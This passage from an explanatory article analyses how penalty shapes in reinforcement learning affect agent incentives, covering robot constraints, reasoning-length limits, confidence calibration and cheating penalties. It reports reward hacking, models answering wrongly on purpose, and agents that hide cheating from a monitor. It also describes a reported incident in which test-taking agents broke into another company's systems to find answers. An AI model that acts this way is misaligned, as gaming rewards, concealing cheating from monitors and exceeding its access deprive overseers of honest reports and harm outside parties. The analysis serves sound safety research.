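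Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues argue that this gives the agent an incentive to break the limits. Whether the agent gains from a violation depends on the rest of the reward. If the task reward is 10 and the power penalty is 4, the agent receives 6, and a violation severe enough to raise δ to 1 reduces this to zero. If the task reward is 2 and the penalty is 6, the agent receives −4, and the same violation raises this to zero. It also prevents any negative rewards in later steps. A policy that has not yet learned the task is more likely to receive a negative reward like this.

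The proposed fix replaces every penalty with a reward that cannot fall below zero. Instead of losing λψ, the agent earns an amount proportional to exp(−ψ/μ), where μ is a constant. This amount is greatest when the robot uses no power and approaches zero as power rises. Since the total is never negative, a larger δ can only reduce it. But the fix does not restore marginal deterrence at the extreme, because when δ is 1 the agent still receives nothing, however much power it uses.

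Under the replacement, the reward the agent loses by using power, 1 − exp(−ψ/μ), rises quickly at first and then levels off, like a smooth version of the capped penalty. The designers set μ to half the motors' nominal peak power, so the agent loses about 86% of this reward by going from zero to peak power, but only another 12% by going from the peak to twice the peak.

The trained robot broke no hard limits in testing and spent up to ten times less time violating soft ones than a robot trained without limits. This comparison tests the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the switch from penalties to rewards contributed, and the support for that switch comes from the algebra instead.

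### Quadratic and exact penalties

Suppose an agent gains 1 for each unit of violation, z, and faces the convex penalty 5z². It maximizes z − 5z², so it stops where the marginal penalty, 10z, equals 1, which is at z = 0.1. With a penalty of 50z² it would stop at 0.01, and with 500z² at 0.001. It never reaches zero, because for a small enough violation the marginal penalty is always less than the marginal gain of 1.

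A linear penalty of 5z stops the violation completely, because each unit of violation brings the agent a gain of 1 and a loss of 5. Any slope above 1 would do the same, but at a slope of 0.9 the agent would violate as much as it could. Mathematicians call the linear version an exact penalty because a finite slope is enough to enforce the limit exactly. The convex version is a quadratic penalty.

Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, applied a quadratic penalty to agents rewarded for visiting as many different situations as possible while staying within a limit. In a small grid world, violations shrank steadily as the penalty's weight increased. Once the weight was large enough to keep the agent within the limit, raising it further hardly changed how widely the agent explored. Higher weights also slowed learning, which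 took about 2,200 rounds of training at the lowest weight and 10,000 at the highest.

Wolf and colleagues' theory has the same pattern as the example. To guarantee a violation of at most ε, the weight must grow in proportion to 1/ε. The number of training runs required for the guarantee grows roughly as 1/ε⁶, so halving the permitted violation multiplies the number of runs by about 64. They expect real training to need far fewer.

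A quadratic penalty is smooth, but a linear penalty has a kink at the limit, where the marginal penalty jumps from zero to its full value. This kink complicates training methods that follow the gradient of the reward. Designers also rarely know in advance how steep a linear penalty needs to be. Many therefore use a primal-dual method, which adjusts the slope during training, raising it while the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it while the agent stays below.

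The example suggests that this can go wrong because small changes in the slope around the gain can cause large swings in violations. If the gain is 1 per unit, the agent violates as much as possible at a slope of 0.9 and not at all at 1.1. In the grid world, Wolf and colleagues checked the policies from the last 1,000 rounds of training. With the quadratic penalty, 92% were at most 0.01 over the limit, compared with 51% for a primal-dual method. In a task where a cart swings up a pole while staying within a narrow stretch of track, the figures were 94% and 53%.

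Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) argue in *CSPO* that penalties with a fixed weight need careful tuning, because a low weight leads to persistent violations and a high one makes the agent too cautious. Wolf and colleagues found that the choice of weight made little difference, but their agents earned reward for exploring, whereas a robot rewarded for speed may have more to gain from crossing the limit.

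CSPO combines the two shapes, so its marginal penalty is an adjustable linear slope plus an amount that grows with the violation. In the earlier example, a slope of 0.5 and a quadratic penalty of 5z² would together hold the violation at 0.05, and raising the slope to 1 would reduce it to zero. The quadratic part takes effect as soon as the agent exceeds the limit, and the linear part gradually removes the violation that a quadratic penalty alone would leave. Belouadah and colleagues prove that the combined penalty leaves the solutions of the original problem unchanged, and they report that agents return to safety faster in navigation and walking tasks.

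### Budgets on average cost

The limits in these two studies apply to averages. In the standard formulation, which Belouadah and colleagues use, each step has a cost, and the expected total cost of an episode must not exceed a budget d. This definition does not restrict how the cost is spread across episodes.

Suppose the budget allows an average cost of 10 per episode. A policy can meet it by incurring a cost of 10 in every episode, or by incurring a cost of 1,000 in one episode out of 100 and no cost in the rest. If a cost of 10 brings a gain of 10 and a cost of 1,000 brings a gain of 3,000, the first policy gains an average of 10 per episode and the second gains 30. The budget then gives the agent an incentive to save its allowance for rare, severe violations.

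A quadratic penalty does not prevent this if it applies to the average. Wolf and colleagues square the amount by which the agent's average behaviour exceeds the limit, so both policies in the example receive the same penalty because they have the same average. To discourage large violations, the designer would have to square the cost of each violation before averaging. The steady policy would then have an average squared cost of 100 and the erratic one 10,000.

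Discounting loosens the budget further. In most RL, a reward or violation counts for less the later it comes. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, a budget of 10 allows a violation of 10 at the start of an episode, or of about 27 after 100 steps.

The method behind the lunar robot starts instead from a limit on the probability of a violation. The steady policy violates every time, so by that measure it is 100 times as bad as the erratic one. The termination probability, δ, does increase with the size of the violation, but only until it reaches its cap.

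### Penalties without a reward for the task

Whatever the shape of a penalty schedule, an agent that commits no violations gets the lowest penalty, and it can usually avoid violations by doing nothing. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, call this the inaction trap. They trained a language model to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. When the only training signal was a penalty for steps that produced errors, the model's success rate fell to almost zero in all three runs. Three other signals, which rewarded valid steps or progress without any penalty, kept the model working in every run. When they combined the penalty with a reward for progress, two runs collapsed and one solved every problem.

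The trap can also appear when there is a reward for finishing the task. In these experiments, the agent attempts the same task several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Suppose four attempts all fail, with three, two, one and no violations. None earns the reward for success, so their scores differ only by the penalty. If the agent avoided violations in the last attempt by doing nothing, training reinforces doing nothing. This happens more often on harder tasks.

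Penalties worked much better when the agent was also rewarded for success. Li and Shi tested a small language model on tasks that required typing computer commands, with a penalty for destructive ones such as deleting a database. The model trained with the penalty averaged 0.66 violations per task, compared with 3.71 for a model trained only on success. It also issued about 13 productive commands per task instead of 4. Both models solved only about a tenth of the tasks, so the result does not show how a penalty affects an agent that usually succeeds.

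The full method also rewards compliant actions and gives the model a few examples of them. These additions matter because training can only reinforce behaviour that occurs. In one test, the model had to read an access file before changing a protected one, or its changes would silently fail. It never read the access file on its own, so rewarding that step could have no effect. After a single demonstration, it learned the task perfectly.

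These experiments apply the same penalty to every prohibited action, so the total penalty rises linearly with the number of violations, regardless of their seriousness. An agent that gained more from deleting a database than from deleting a file would have no reason to delete the file instead.

Other researchers avoid early inaction by phasing penalties in. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues raised the maximum termination probability for soft limits from 5% to 25% over the first 60% of training. In the simulated economy, Zheng and colleagues first trained the agents without taxes, then gradually raised the highest permitted tax rate from 10% to 100%.

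### Length limits for reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. This can take thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), many of them unnecessary, so developers penalize length during training. Here the violation is the number of tokens above a target, which a program can count exactly.

*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) puts several of these schedules in a common form. The table shows the reward for a correct answer when the target is 4,000 tokens. The slopes for L1-Max and L1-Exact are illustrative.

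| Schedule | 1,000 tokens | 3,900 tokens | 4,100 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cut-off | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| LASER | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| L1-Max | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| L1-Exact | 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.6 |

The hard cut-off and LASER, Liu, Zhou and colleagues' method, are threshold penalties. Under the cut-off, a correct answer over the limit scores the same as a wrong one, while under LASER it loses only a bonus. L1-Max's reward is flat for short answers, falls around the target length and is flat again for long ones. L1-Exact's reward peaks at the target and falls on both sides, so it also penalizes answers that are too short and gives the model a reason to pad them.

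The size of the jump can determine whether a model stops at the threshold. Suppose a hard question takes 8,000 tokens to answer with a 90% chance of being right, or 4,000 tokens with a 60% chance. Under the cut-off, the long answer always counts as wrong and loses 0.5, while the short one earns 0.4 on average, so the model does better to answer briefly. LASER also deducts 0.5 for a wrong answer, but a correct long answer still earns 1. The short answer then earns 0.7 on average and the long one 0.85, so the model does better to give up the bonus. Similarly, an agent far enough above a threshold does better to accept the penalty than to hide.

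If extra tokens help, answers under a hard cut-off should cluster just below it. Averages show little evidence of this. Liu, Zhou and colleagues trained a small model with three cut-offs and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems, the hardest of which was AIME.

| Cut-off in training | Average length, AIME | Average length, all four sets | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 15,956 | 10,177 | 56.9% |
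| 8,192 tokens | 4,465 | 2,915 | 55.3% |
| 6,144 tokens | 2,821 | 2,009 | 52.3% |
| 4,096 tokens | 2,481 | 1,646 | 49.4% |

The averages for all four sets are 33–40% of the cut-off, but during training more than 45% of answers overran the limit at first, and more than 10% still did after 200 steps. Answer lengths therefore varied widely, and a model with such varied lengths can earn more reward by leaving a margin. If its answers vary by 500 tokens either way, answers averaging 3,900 tokens would often exceed the limit and lose the whole reward, while answers averaging 3,500 would stay within it. German drivers with unreliable speedometers had a similar reason to stay well below a fine threshold.

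Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) suggest a different reason in *DLER*. When they cut answers off at 4,000 tokens, their model's answers levelled off at about 2,000 during training. They attribute this to easy questions, which the model could answer briefly and which came to dominate training. When they discarded questions on which all 16 attempts succeeded or all failed, answers shortened at first and then grew towards the limit, as the theory of thresholds would predict for questions on which extra tokens matter.

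Part of that growth may come from discarding easy questions, which raises the average length even if the model answers each question exactly as before. On the AIME problems, which stayed the same throughout, the model trained with the full DLER method used fewer tokens than one trained with a simpler version.

More suggestive evidence comes from the answers that DLER's larger model got wrong on AIME. They averaged roughly 3,900 tokens (131 steps of about 30 tokens each), compared with about 3,100 for correct answers. The test allowed up to 32,000 tokens, so the model had apparently learned to give up near the old limit. But a mixture of much shorter and much longer answers could also average 3,900 tokens. Determining whether the answers bunch near the limit would require the full distribution of lengths, as in tax research.

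A LASER model of the same size, with a target of about 4,000 tokens, averaged 5,691 tokens on AIME, compared with 3,230 for the DLER model. This would be expected from LASER's smaller jump in the penalty, since a model can exceed the target without losing the whole reward. However, the two models were also trained differently, and this LASER variant encourages longer attempts on questions the model gets wrong.

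Liu, Dong and colleagues used their own training method with four length penalties: a hard cut-off, L1-Max, LASER and a cosine curve. No shape gave both shorter and more accurate answers than the others, and each gave a different balance between length and accuracy. Training with the cut-off took the least compute, because the program could stop generating an answer at the limit.

A flat stretch in the penalty below the target length also protects against answers that are too short. Some methods have no flat stretch and instead reward an answer for being shorter than the model's other attempts at the same question, so the model can always increase its reward by writing less. Liu, Zhou and colleagues found reward hacking with one such method, as accuracy initially fell during training while the total reward rose.

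### Covering dirt instead of removing it

In all these experiments, a program measured the income, power, commands or tokens directly, so the agents could not lower the penalty by hiding anything. They could if the penalty depended on what a camera recorded. Suppose a robot in a simulated room loses 2 points for each dirty tile still visible at the end. It loses 3 points in time and energy for each tile it cleans, and 1 point for each tile it covers with a mat. The robot covers every dirty tile. If the designer doubles the penalty to 4, cleaning becomes better than leaving the dirt visible, but covering still loses the fewest points, so the robot still covers every dirty tile.

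A separate penalty on covering dirt can change the robot's choice, as in Stanley's remedy for concealed crimes. A penalty of 2.5 raises the total deduction for covering a tile to 3.5. The robot then cleans if the penalty for visible dirt is 4, but leaves the dirt visible if that penalty is 2. The penalty on covering stops the concealment in both cases, but cleaning is worthwhile only if the penalty for visible dirt is high enough.

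The result also depends on how reliably the program detects the mats. If it detects half of them, covering dirt reduces the robot's reward by only 2.25 on average, and the robot goes back to covering. The penalty would have to exceed 4 to make cleaning the better choice. Even then, the robot must have cleaned a tile at least once during training to learn to clean. If it has only ever covered dirt or ignored it, penalizing the mats will teach it to ignore the dirt.

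## Penalties for wrong answers and the confidence language models report

A language model can hide uncertainty by presenting a guess as a fact. Developers can ask the model to state its confidence q, the probability that its answer is right, and penalize the gap between q and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The shape of that penalty determines whether the model gains by stating its true chance of being right.

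### Penalties that make honesty pay

Suppose a model's answer has a 70% chance of being right. The scorer has no access to that probability, only to the result, which it counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right and states a confidence of q. Under a linear penalty, it loses 1 − q if its answer is right and q if it is wrong, so its expected penalty is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, or 0.7 − 0.4q. This is lowest at q = 1, so the model does best to claim certainty. If it had only a 30% chance of being right, it would do best to state a confidence of 0.

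The Brier score squares the distance, so the expected penalty becomes 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q². Its slope is 2(q − 0.7), so the penalty is lowest at q = 0.7. Log loss, another common choice, sets the penalty at −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The table shows the expected penalty under each rule, and under a rule that ignores q and sets the penalty at 1 for any wrong answer.

| Expected penalty | q = 0.5 | q = 0.7 | q = 0.9 | q = 1 |
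|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Squared (Brier) | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Log loss | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.76 | Infinite |
| Correctness only | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under the linear penalty, each extra percentage point of confidence lowers the penalty by 0.01 when the answer is right and raises it by 0.01 when the answer is wrong, however confident the model already is. Since the answer is usually right, more confidence always lowers the expected penalty. Under the squared penalty, as confidence rises, each extra point adds more to the penalty when the answer is wrong and subtracts less when it is right, and the two effects balance at a confidence of 0.7. The linear shape removes the incentive to split violations or gamble, but here it gives the model an incentive to report full confidence.

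*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) defines a scoring rule as proper if no stated confidence has a lower expected penalty than the true probability. The rule is strictly proper if every other stated confidence has a higher expected penalty. The Brier score and log loss are strictly proper, and the linear penalty is not proper. A score for correctness alone is proper but not strictly proper, because every stated confidence q has the same expected penalty.

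### A penalty that sets a threshold for answering

Users often need a model to decide whether to answer at all. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and abstaining earns 0. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − L(1 − p), which is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). A designer who wants the model to answer only when its confidence exceeds t should therefore set L = t/(1 − t).

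This penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. A model with a 70% chance of being right expects to gain 0.4 by answering when the penalty is 1, but to lose 0.2 when it is 3. A threshold of t also results if a wrong answer earns nothing and abstaining earns t.

Most tests of language models don't penalize wrong answers, so guessing scores at least as well as abstaining. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini abstained on almost none of the questions and got more than three-quarters of them wrong, yet it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained more often and made far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust to it.

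### Training for accuracy and honesty together

Damani and colleagues added a Brier penalty to the reward in reinforcement learning. Their method, RLCR, has the model reason about the question, answer it, analyse its own uncertainty and state a confidence, q. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between q and that 1 or 0.

Honesty and accuracy are compatible under this reward. For a model that states its true probability p of being correct, the expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p), so the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². Raising the chance of being correct from 60% to 70% raises the expected reward from 0.36 to 0.49.

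They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on two paragraphs. For some questions they removed one or both paragraphs, so that the model had good reason to be unsure. They compared it with a copy rewarded only for correctness.

The main measure was calibration error, which is computed by grouping answers by stated confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps. On HotpotQA, it was 0.37 after training on correctness alone and 0.03 after RLCR, while accuracy was 63.0% and 62.1%. A model that reported 100% confidence in every answer and was right 63% of the time would also have a calibration error of 0.37. Training on correctness alone gave the model no incentive to report lower confidence, because the reward did not depend on stated confidence.

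A low calibration error doesn't show that a model's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, because a model that is right 62% of the time could achieve it by stating 62% for every answer. RLCR's confidence did carry some information about individual answers. It was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The improvement partly carried over to six other sets of questions on which the model had not trained. Calibration error on these sets was 0.40 before any training, 0.46 after training on correctness alone and 0.21 after RLCR. Adding the confidence penalty reversed the worsening caused by ordinary training, though the model's stated confidence was still well off on these questions.

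### Answering wrongly on purpose

The correctness reward is essential. If the Brier penalty were the only reward, a model with a 70% chance of being right would lose 0.21 on average by answering honestly, but could lose nothing by writing nonsense and stating a confidence of 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*.

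A correctness reward that is too small leaves the same incentive on harder questions. Suppose the designer doubles the Brier penalty but still gives 1 for a right answer. A model with a 70% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.42 = 0.28 and should answer. At 40%, its expected score is 0.4 − 0.48 = −0.08, so a nonsense answer scores higher. The break-even point is 50%, or about 65% if log loss replaces the Brier penalty.

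Tan and colleagues prove when a reward is free of this incentive. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. Three conditions are necessary and sufficient:

- The slopes balance at every level of confidence, so that q × f′(q) + (1 − q) × g′(q) = 0.
- As q rises, f never falls and g never rises.
- When q is close to 0, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

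The first two conditions make the true probability a best choice of q. The third removes the gain from answering wrongly. If the penalty is k times the Brier score, a right answer with q near 0 earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so k can be at most 1, which is the value RLCR uses.

Such rewards are closely related to the abstention rule, because stating a confidence of 70% is like agreeing to answer at every threshold below 70% and abstaining at every one above it. Tan and colleagues show that any reward meeting the three conditions is a weighted sum of the payoffs at all those thresholds, plus constants. Weighting each threshold t by 2(1 − t) gives 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward.

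They tested several rewards on a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters. BigMath and DeepMath-103K contain mathematics problems, and the modified HotpotQA lacks some of the relevant text. The table shows the share of right answers after training.

| Training reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
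| Correctness only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| Log loss only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and log loss | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| Correctness and Brier | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 65.0% |

On every dataset, the model stopped giving right answers when it got no reward for correctness. Doubling the Brier penalty cut accuracy on the modified HotpotQA by about a sixth for easy questions and by more than half for hard ones, as expected if the model gives up where it is least likely to be right. Some of its responses were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Such a response is honest, but if the model could have been right 40% of the time, it has withheld a useful answer. This behavior resembles the inaction that Li and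 Shi found when they penalized errors without rewarding progress.

The theory predicts the direction of these changes better than their size. On the hard BigMath problems, the model was right about a third of the time, yet it hardly gave up under the double penalty. On DeepMath it gave up completely, even on easy problems that it could learn to solve 53% of the time. This may be because the incentive depends on the model's accuracy during training, so a model that starts well below the break-even accuracy may give up before it learns enough to pass it.

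### The risk of an unbounded penalty

Log loss has no maximum, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1. Under log loss, a right answer given with 1% confidence loses 4.6, and one given with 0.01% confidence loses 9.2. No fixed reward for correctness can offset every such loss. Even if a right answer earned 5, a model with less than about a 1.8% chance of being right would still score better by deliberately answering wrongly. This is why Damani and colleagues limit their proof to bounded scoring rules.

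Limiting the range of q solves this problem. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the lowest confidence the model could state counted as 1/202. When they scaled down log loss so that a right answer at that confidence earned zero reward rather than a negative one, accuracy stayed close to that of training on correctness alone. They suggest keeping q between 1/203 and 202/203. But as with other capped penalties, the model then has no reason to distinguish values beyond the limit.

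A penalty that is unbounded only for confident wrong answers can still satisfy the three conditions. Tan and colleagues tested one such schedule, which gives a reward of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the reported confidence. But accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems was 33%, compared with 53% after training on correctness alone. The reward gave no incentive to answer wrongly, so the lower accuracy may have come from the training process.

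The abstention penalty, t/(1 − t), is also unbounded. It is 9 at a threshold of 90%, 99 at 99% and 999 at 99.9%. When training mixes many thresholds, a few errors at the highest ones can outweigh everything else the model learns from. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that abstention rates fluctuated sharply during training with the full penalty.

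Their solution multiplies all the rewards at a given threshold t by a power of 1 − t. If the multiplier is 1 − t itself, a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and abstaining still earns 0. At a threshold of 90%, the rewards are 0.1 and −0.9 instead of 1 and −9. Since the ratio is the same, answering is still worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above 90%.

### Penalties stated in the prompt

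A penalty written into a question differs from one applied in training because the model can read it but may never have gained or lost reward by responding to it.

Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, with stated thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At 75% and 90%, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

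Small open models hardly responded to the stated threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four models with 3–8 billion parameters on 500 factual questions. At a stated threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by only 0.8 percentage points.

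With the extra line, more than 90% of questions already went unanswered, so abstention had little room to increase. Without the line it had plenty of room, yet it fell by 5.5 points as the threshold rose. Wording again mattered more than the threshold, since two paraphrases of the same 75% rule led to abstention rates of 35% and 10%.

To check whether the models knew the rule but misjudged their own chances of being right, Moon told them the probability that a given answer was right and asked whether to give it or abstain. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, reached 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two models had to decide whether to give their own answers, raising the threshold increased their abstention by only about 3 points. It is evidently easier for a model to apply a threshold to a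 given probability than to its own uncertainty.

*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (Kim and Jung, 2026) removed the right option from 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions. A right answer was nominally worth 4 points and abstaining 0. On questions that GPT-5-mini had consistently solved with the right option present, it chose a wrong option 13.1% of the time when the penalty for a wrong answer was 0.5 points, and 13.2% when the penalty was 2. Telling the model that there might be no valid option had a larger effect, cutting the rate from 23.5% to 12.8% at a penalty of 1.

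This is weaker evidence against threshold-following than Moon's. With these scores, answering is worthwhile above 11% confidence when the penalty is 0.5 and above 33% when it is 2. A model that was sure its chosen option was right would pick it under both penalties, and one that was sure every option was wrong would abstain under both.

### Training a model to follow the threshold

Earlier efforts to train one model on many thresholds produced almost the same abstention rate at every threshold. He et al. trace this to a step in GRPO, a widely used training method. GRPO compares several answers to the same question by subtracting the group's average reward from each answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation.

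Suppose one attempt gives a wrong answer and three abstain. With a penalty of 1, the wrong attempt scores 0.75 below the average. With a penalty of 9, it scores 6.75 below, but the standard deviation is also nine times as large. Dividing by the standard deviation gives −1.73 in both cases, so the size of the penalty has no effect. It has some effect only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

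He and colleagues removed the division. They began with the full penalty, which gives a strong signal, and gradually moved to the scaled version, which is more stable. After this training, a model with 4 billion parameters abstained on about 19% of questions at a target of 10% and 49% at a target of 90%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%.

The model had therefore learned to respond to the target, but when the target was 90%, its accuracy still fell short on average. The shortfall was largest on obscure facts. On a version of SimpleQA, accuracy among answered questions averaged 38 percentage points below the target, and a model with 30 billion parameters came only slightly closer.

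Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, had less success with Qwen3-14B. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions the model answered by only 2.0 percentage points. The share fell by 2.2 points in a control model trained with the same prompts but a fixed penalty, so there is no sign that the varying penalty taught the model anything about the threshold.

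The division in GRPO cannot explain this result, because Terven and colleagues did not use it. But they used the scaled rewards of 1 − t and −t throughout, and He and colleagues found that a model trained with those rewards also failed to distinguish the targets. The two studies also differed in the amount of training, with 504 questions in one and 30,000 in the other.

Abstention learned in training can also be fragile. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model on examples of when to answer at thresholds of 50% and 90%. At 75%, which the examples did not cover, it answered 1% of questions. Adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" raised that share to more than 93%.

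An alternative is to apply the threshold outside the model. Terven and colleagues trained a separate selector to estimate whether each answer was right, and showed only answers whose estimate passed the threshold. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the selector released answers to 30.9% of questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A simpler filter based on the original model's estimates released answers to 20.2% of questions, and 23.0% of those were wrong.

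The selector's estimates were less reliable on NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions, where its average score was slightly below that of a system that never answers. Moon had a similar result with a simpler filter calibrated on TriviaQA and applied to another set, PopQA. At a threshold of 75%, the filter answered 29% of the questions and also scored worse than never answering.

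## Penalties for detected cheating in language-model training

A model can escape a penalty for cheating if the monitor misses the cheating, but it cannot escape a penalty for overconfidence, because a scorer can compare every stated confidence with the result.

### When concealment pays

In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) models an agent with four options on each task: work honestly, cheat overtly, cheat in a way that the monitor detects less often, or report that the task has no solution. An honest solution earns a reward of 1, and so does cheating unless a penalty removes it. Some tasks have no honest solution, and an agent that refuses to cheat on those gives up and earns nothing.

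Let d₁ be the chance that the monitor detects overt cheating and d₂ the lower chance that it detects concealed cheating. Cheating costs k, and concealing it costs a further c. If detected cheating loses its reward, overt cheating pays 1 − d₁ − k on average and concealed cheating pays 1 − d₂ − k − c. Concealment therefore pays more whenever

d₁ − d₂ > c

or, in words, whenever the gap in detection exceeds the cost of concealing. This is the earlier rule for hiding a whole violation, with the lost reward as the penalty.

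Suppose the monitor detects 90% of overt cheating and 20% of concealed cheating, and both costs are 0.05. Without a penalty, overt cheating has a payoff of 0.95 and concealed cheating 0.90, so the agent has no reason to conceal its cheating. If detected cheating loses the reward, the payoff falls to 0.05 for overt cheating and 0.70 for concealed cheating. On a task with no honest solution, concealed cheating is then the agent's best option. This penalty would stop the agent from cheating only if the monitor detected more than 90% of concealed cheating.

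The developer could add a fine on top of the lost reward. With a fine of F, concealed cheating yields 0.70 − 0.2F, so it becomes unprofitable only when the fine is above 3.5 times the reward. A fine below that level leaves concealed cheating profitable and increases its advantage over overt cheating. For example, a fine of 1 gives concealed cheating a yield of 0.50 and overt cheating a yield of −0.85.

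False alarms raise the fine needed to deter concealed cheating, because an agent that gives up without cheating is sometimes fined too. If the monitor flags 10% of attempts that involve no cheating, the fine must exceed 7. If it flags 20% of them, the same rate as for concealed cheating, no fine is large enough.

Concealed cheating is the better choice mainly on tasks that the agent doubts it can solve. Suppose honest work reduces the reward by 0.1, so that it yields 0.90 on a task the agent knows it can solve. Concealed cheating yields only 0.70, so the penalty restores honest work. If the agent thinks there is a probability w that the task has no solution, honest work yields 0.9(1 − w), and concealed cheating becomes the better choice once w passes about 22%. A fine of 1 raises this threshold to about 44%, so even a fine too small to end concealment can reduce the number of tasks on which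 concealment is the better choice.

Developers give agents some tasks that seem impossible. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the computer systems of the company Hugging Face to look for the answers. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. Hochberg cautions that the incident does not show that earlier training against a monitor had favoured concealment.

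A penalty can also appear to reduce cheating when the model is only concealing it. If 30% of attempts involve overt cheating, the monitor in the example flags 27% of attempts. If the model conceals all of that cheating, the monitor flags 6%. A second monitor that the developer keeps out of training and that detects 60% of concealed cheating would still flag 18%. Hochberg proposes comparing two monitors this way, but the comparison fails if both miss the same cheating.

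The shift to concealed cheating may take a while, because such cheating is rare at first. Hochberg cites an experiment on a reasoning model that lost reward when a second model flagged its cheating. After limited training, the reasoning model was more capable and better behaved, but after prolonged training it still cheated and no longer revealed its intent.

### Removing the reward or paying for reports

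The next table shows the payoffs in the example when the agent knows that a task has no honest solution.

| Rule | Overt cheating | Concealed cheating | Giving up | Reporting the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Detected cheating loses the reward | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, plus a fine of 1 | −0.85 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| No cheating earns a reward | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |
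| Detected cheating loses the reward, and a correct report earns 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.80 |

A developer can remove the reward for cheating by repairing the flaw it exploits, for example by locking the test files and scoring programs on tests the agent never sees. Cheating then takes effort but earns no reward, whether or not a monitor detects it, so the agent gains nothing by hiding it. Hochberg recommends this as the first response. But developers can repair only the flaws they know about, so if they rely on a monitor to find them, the flaws it misses will remain.

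Rewarding reports works if the reward exceeds what concealed cheating earns, which is 0.70 here. As the monitor gets worse, this minimum approaches the full reward for solving a task. A high reward for reports also gives the agent an incentive to report tasks it could have solved, so the developer has to check some reports and give no reward for false ones.

If a report earns 1, checking about 39% of reports removes concealment completely. The agent works honestly on tasks with up to a 22% chance of having no solution and reports the rest. If the developer checks 60%, an uncertain agent risks earning nothing for a false report, so it goes back to concealed cheating on tasks with a 22% to 50% chance of having no solution. If the developer checks only 20%, the agent reports any task with more than about a 9% chance of having no solution. The right rate is hard to find because calculating it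 requires knowing how much concealed cheating the monitor misses, which the monitor's flags do not show.

The order of the changes also matters. Hochberg simulated a small neural network that learned all the tasks together. When the reward for reports was introduced at the same time as the penalty, concealed cheating still prevailed on unsolvable tasks in 50 of 100 runs after 8,000 training updates. When the reward was introduced first, the network ended up reporting those tasks in 98 of 100 runs.

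Hochberg has not tested these conditions on language models. The analysis also holds detection probabilities fixed, but a real policy can change in ways that make a monitor less accurate.

### Proportional penalties, thresholds and dropped answers

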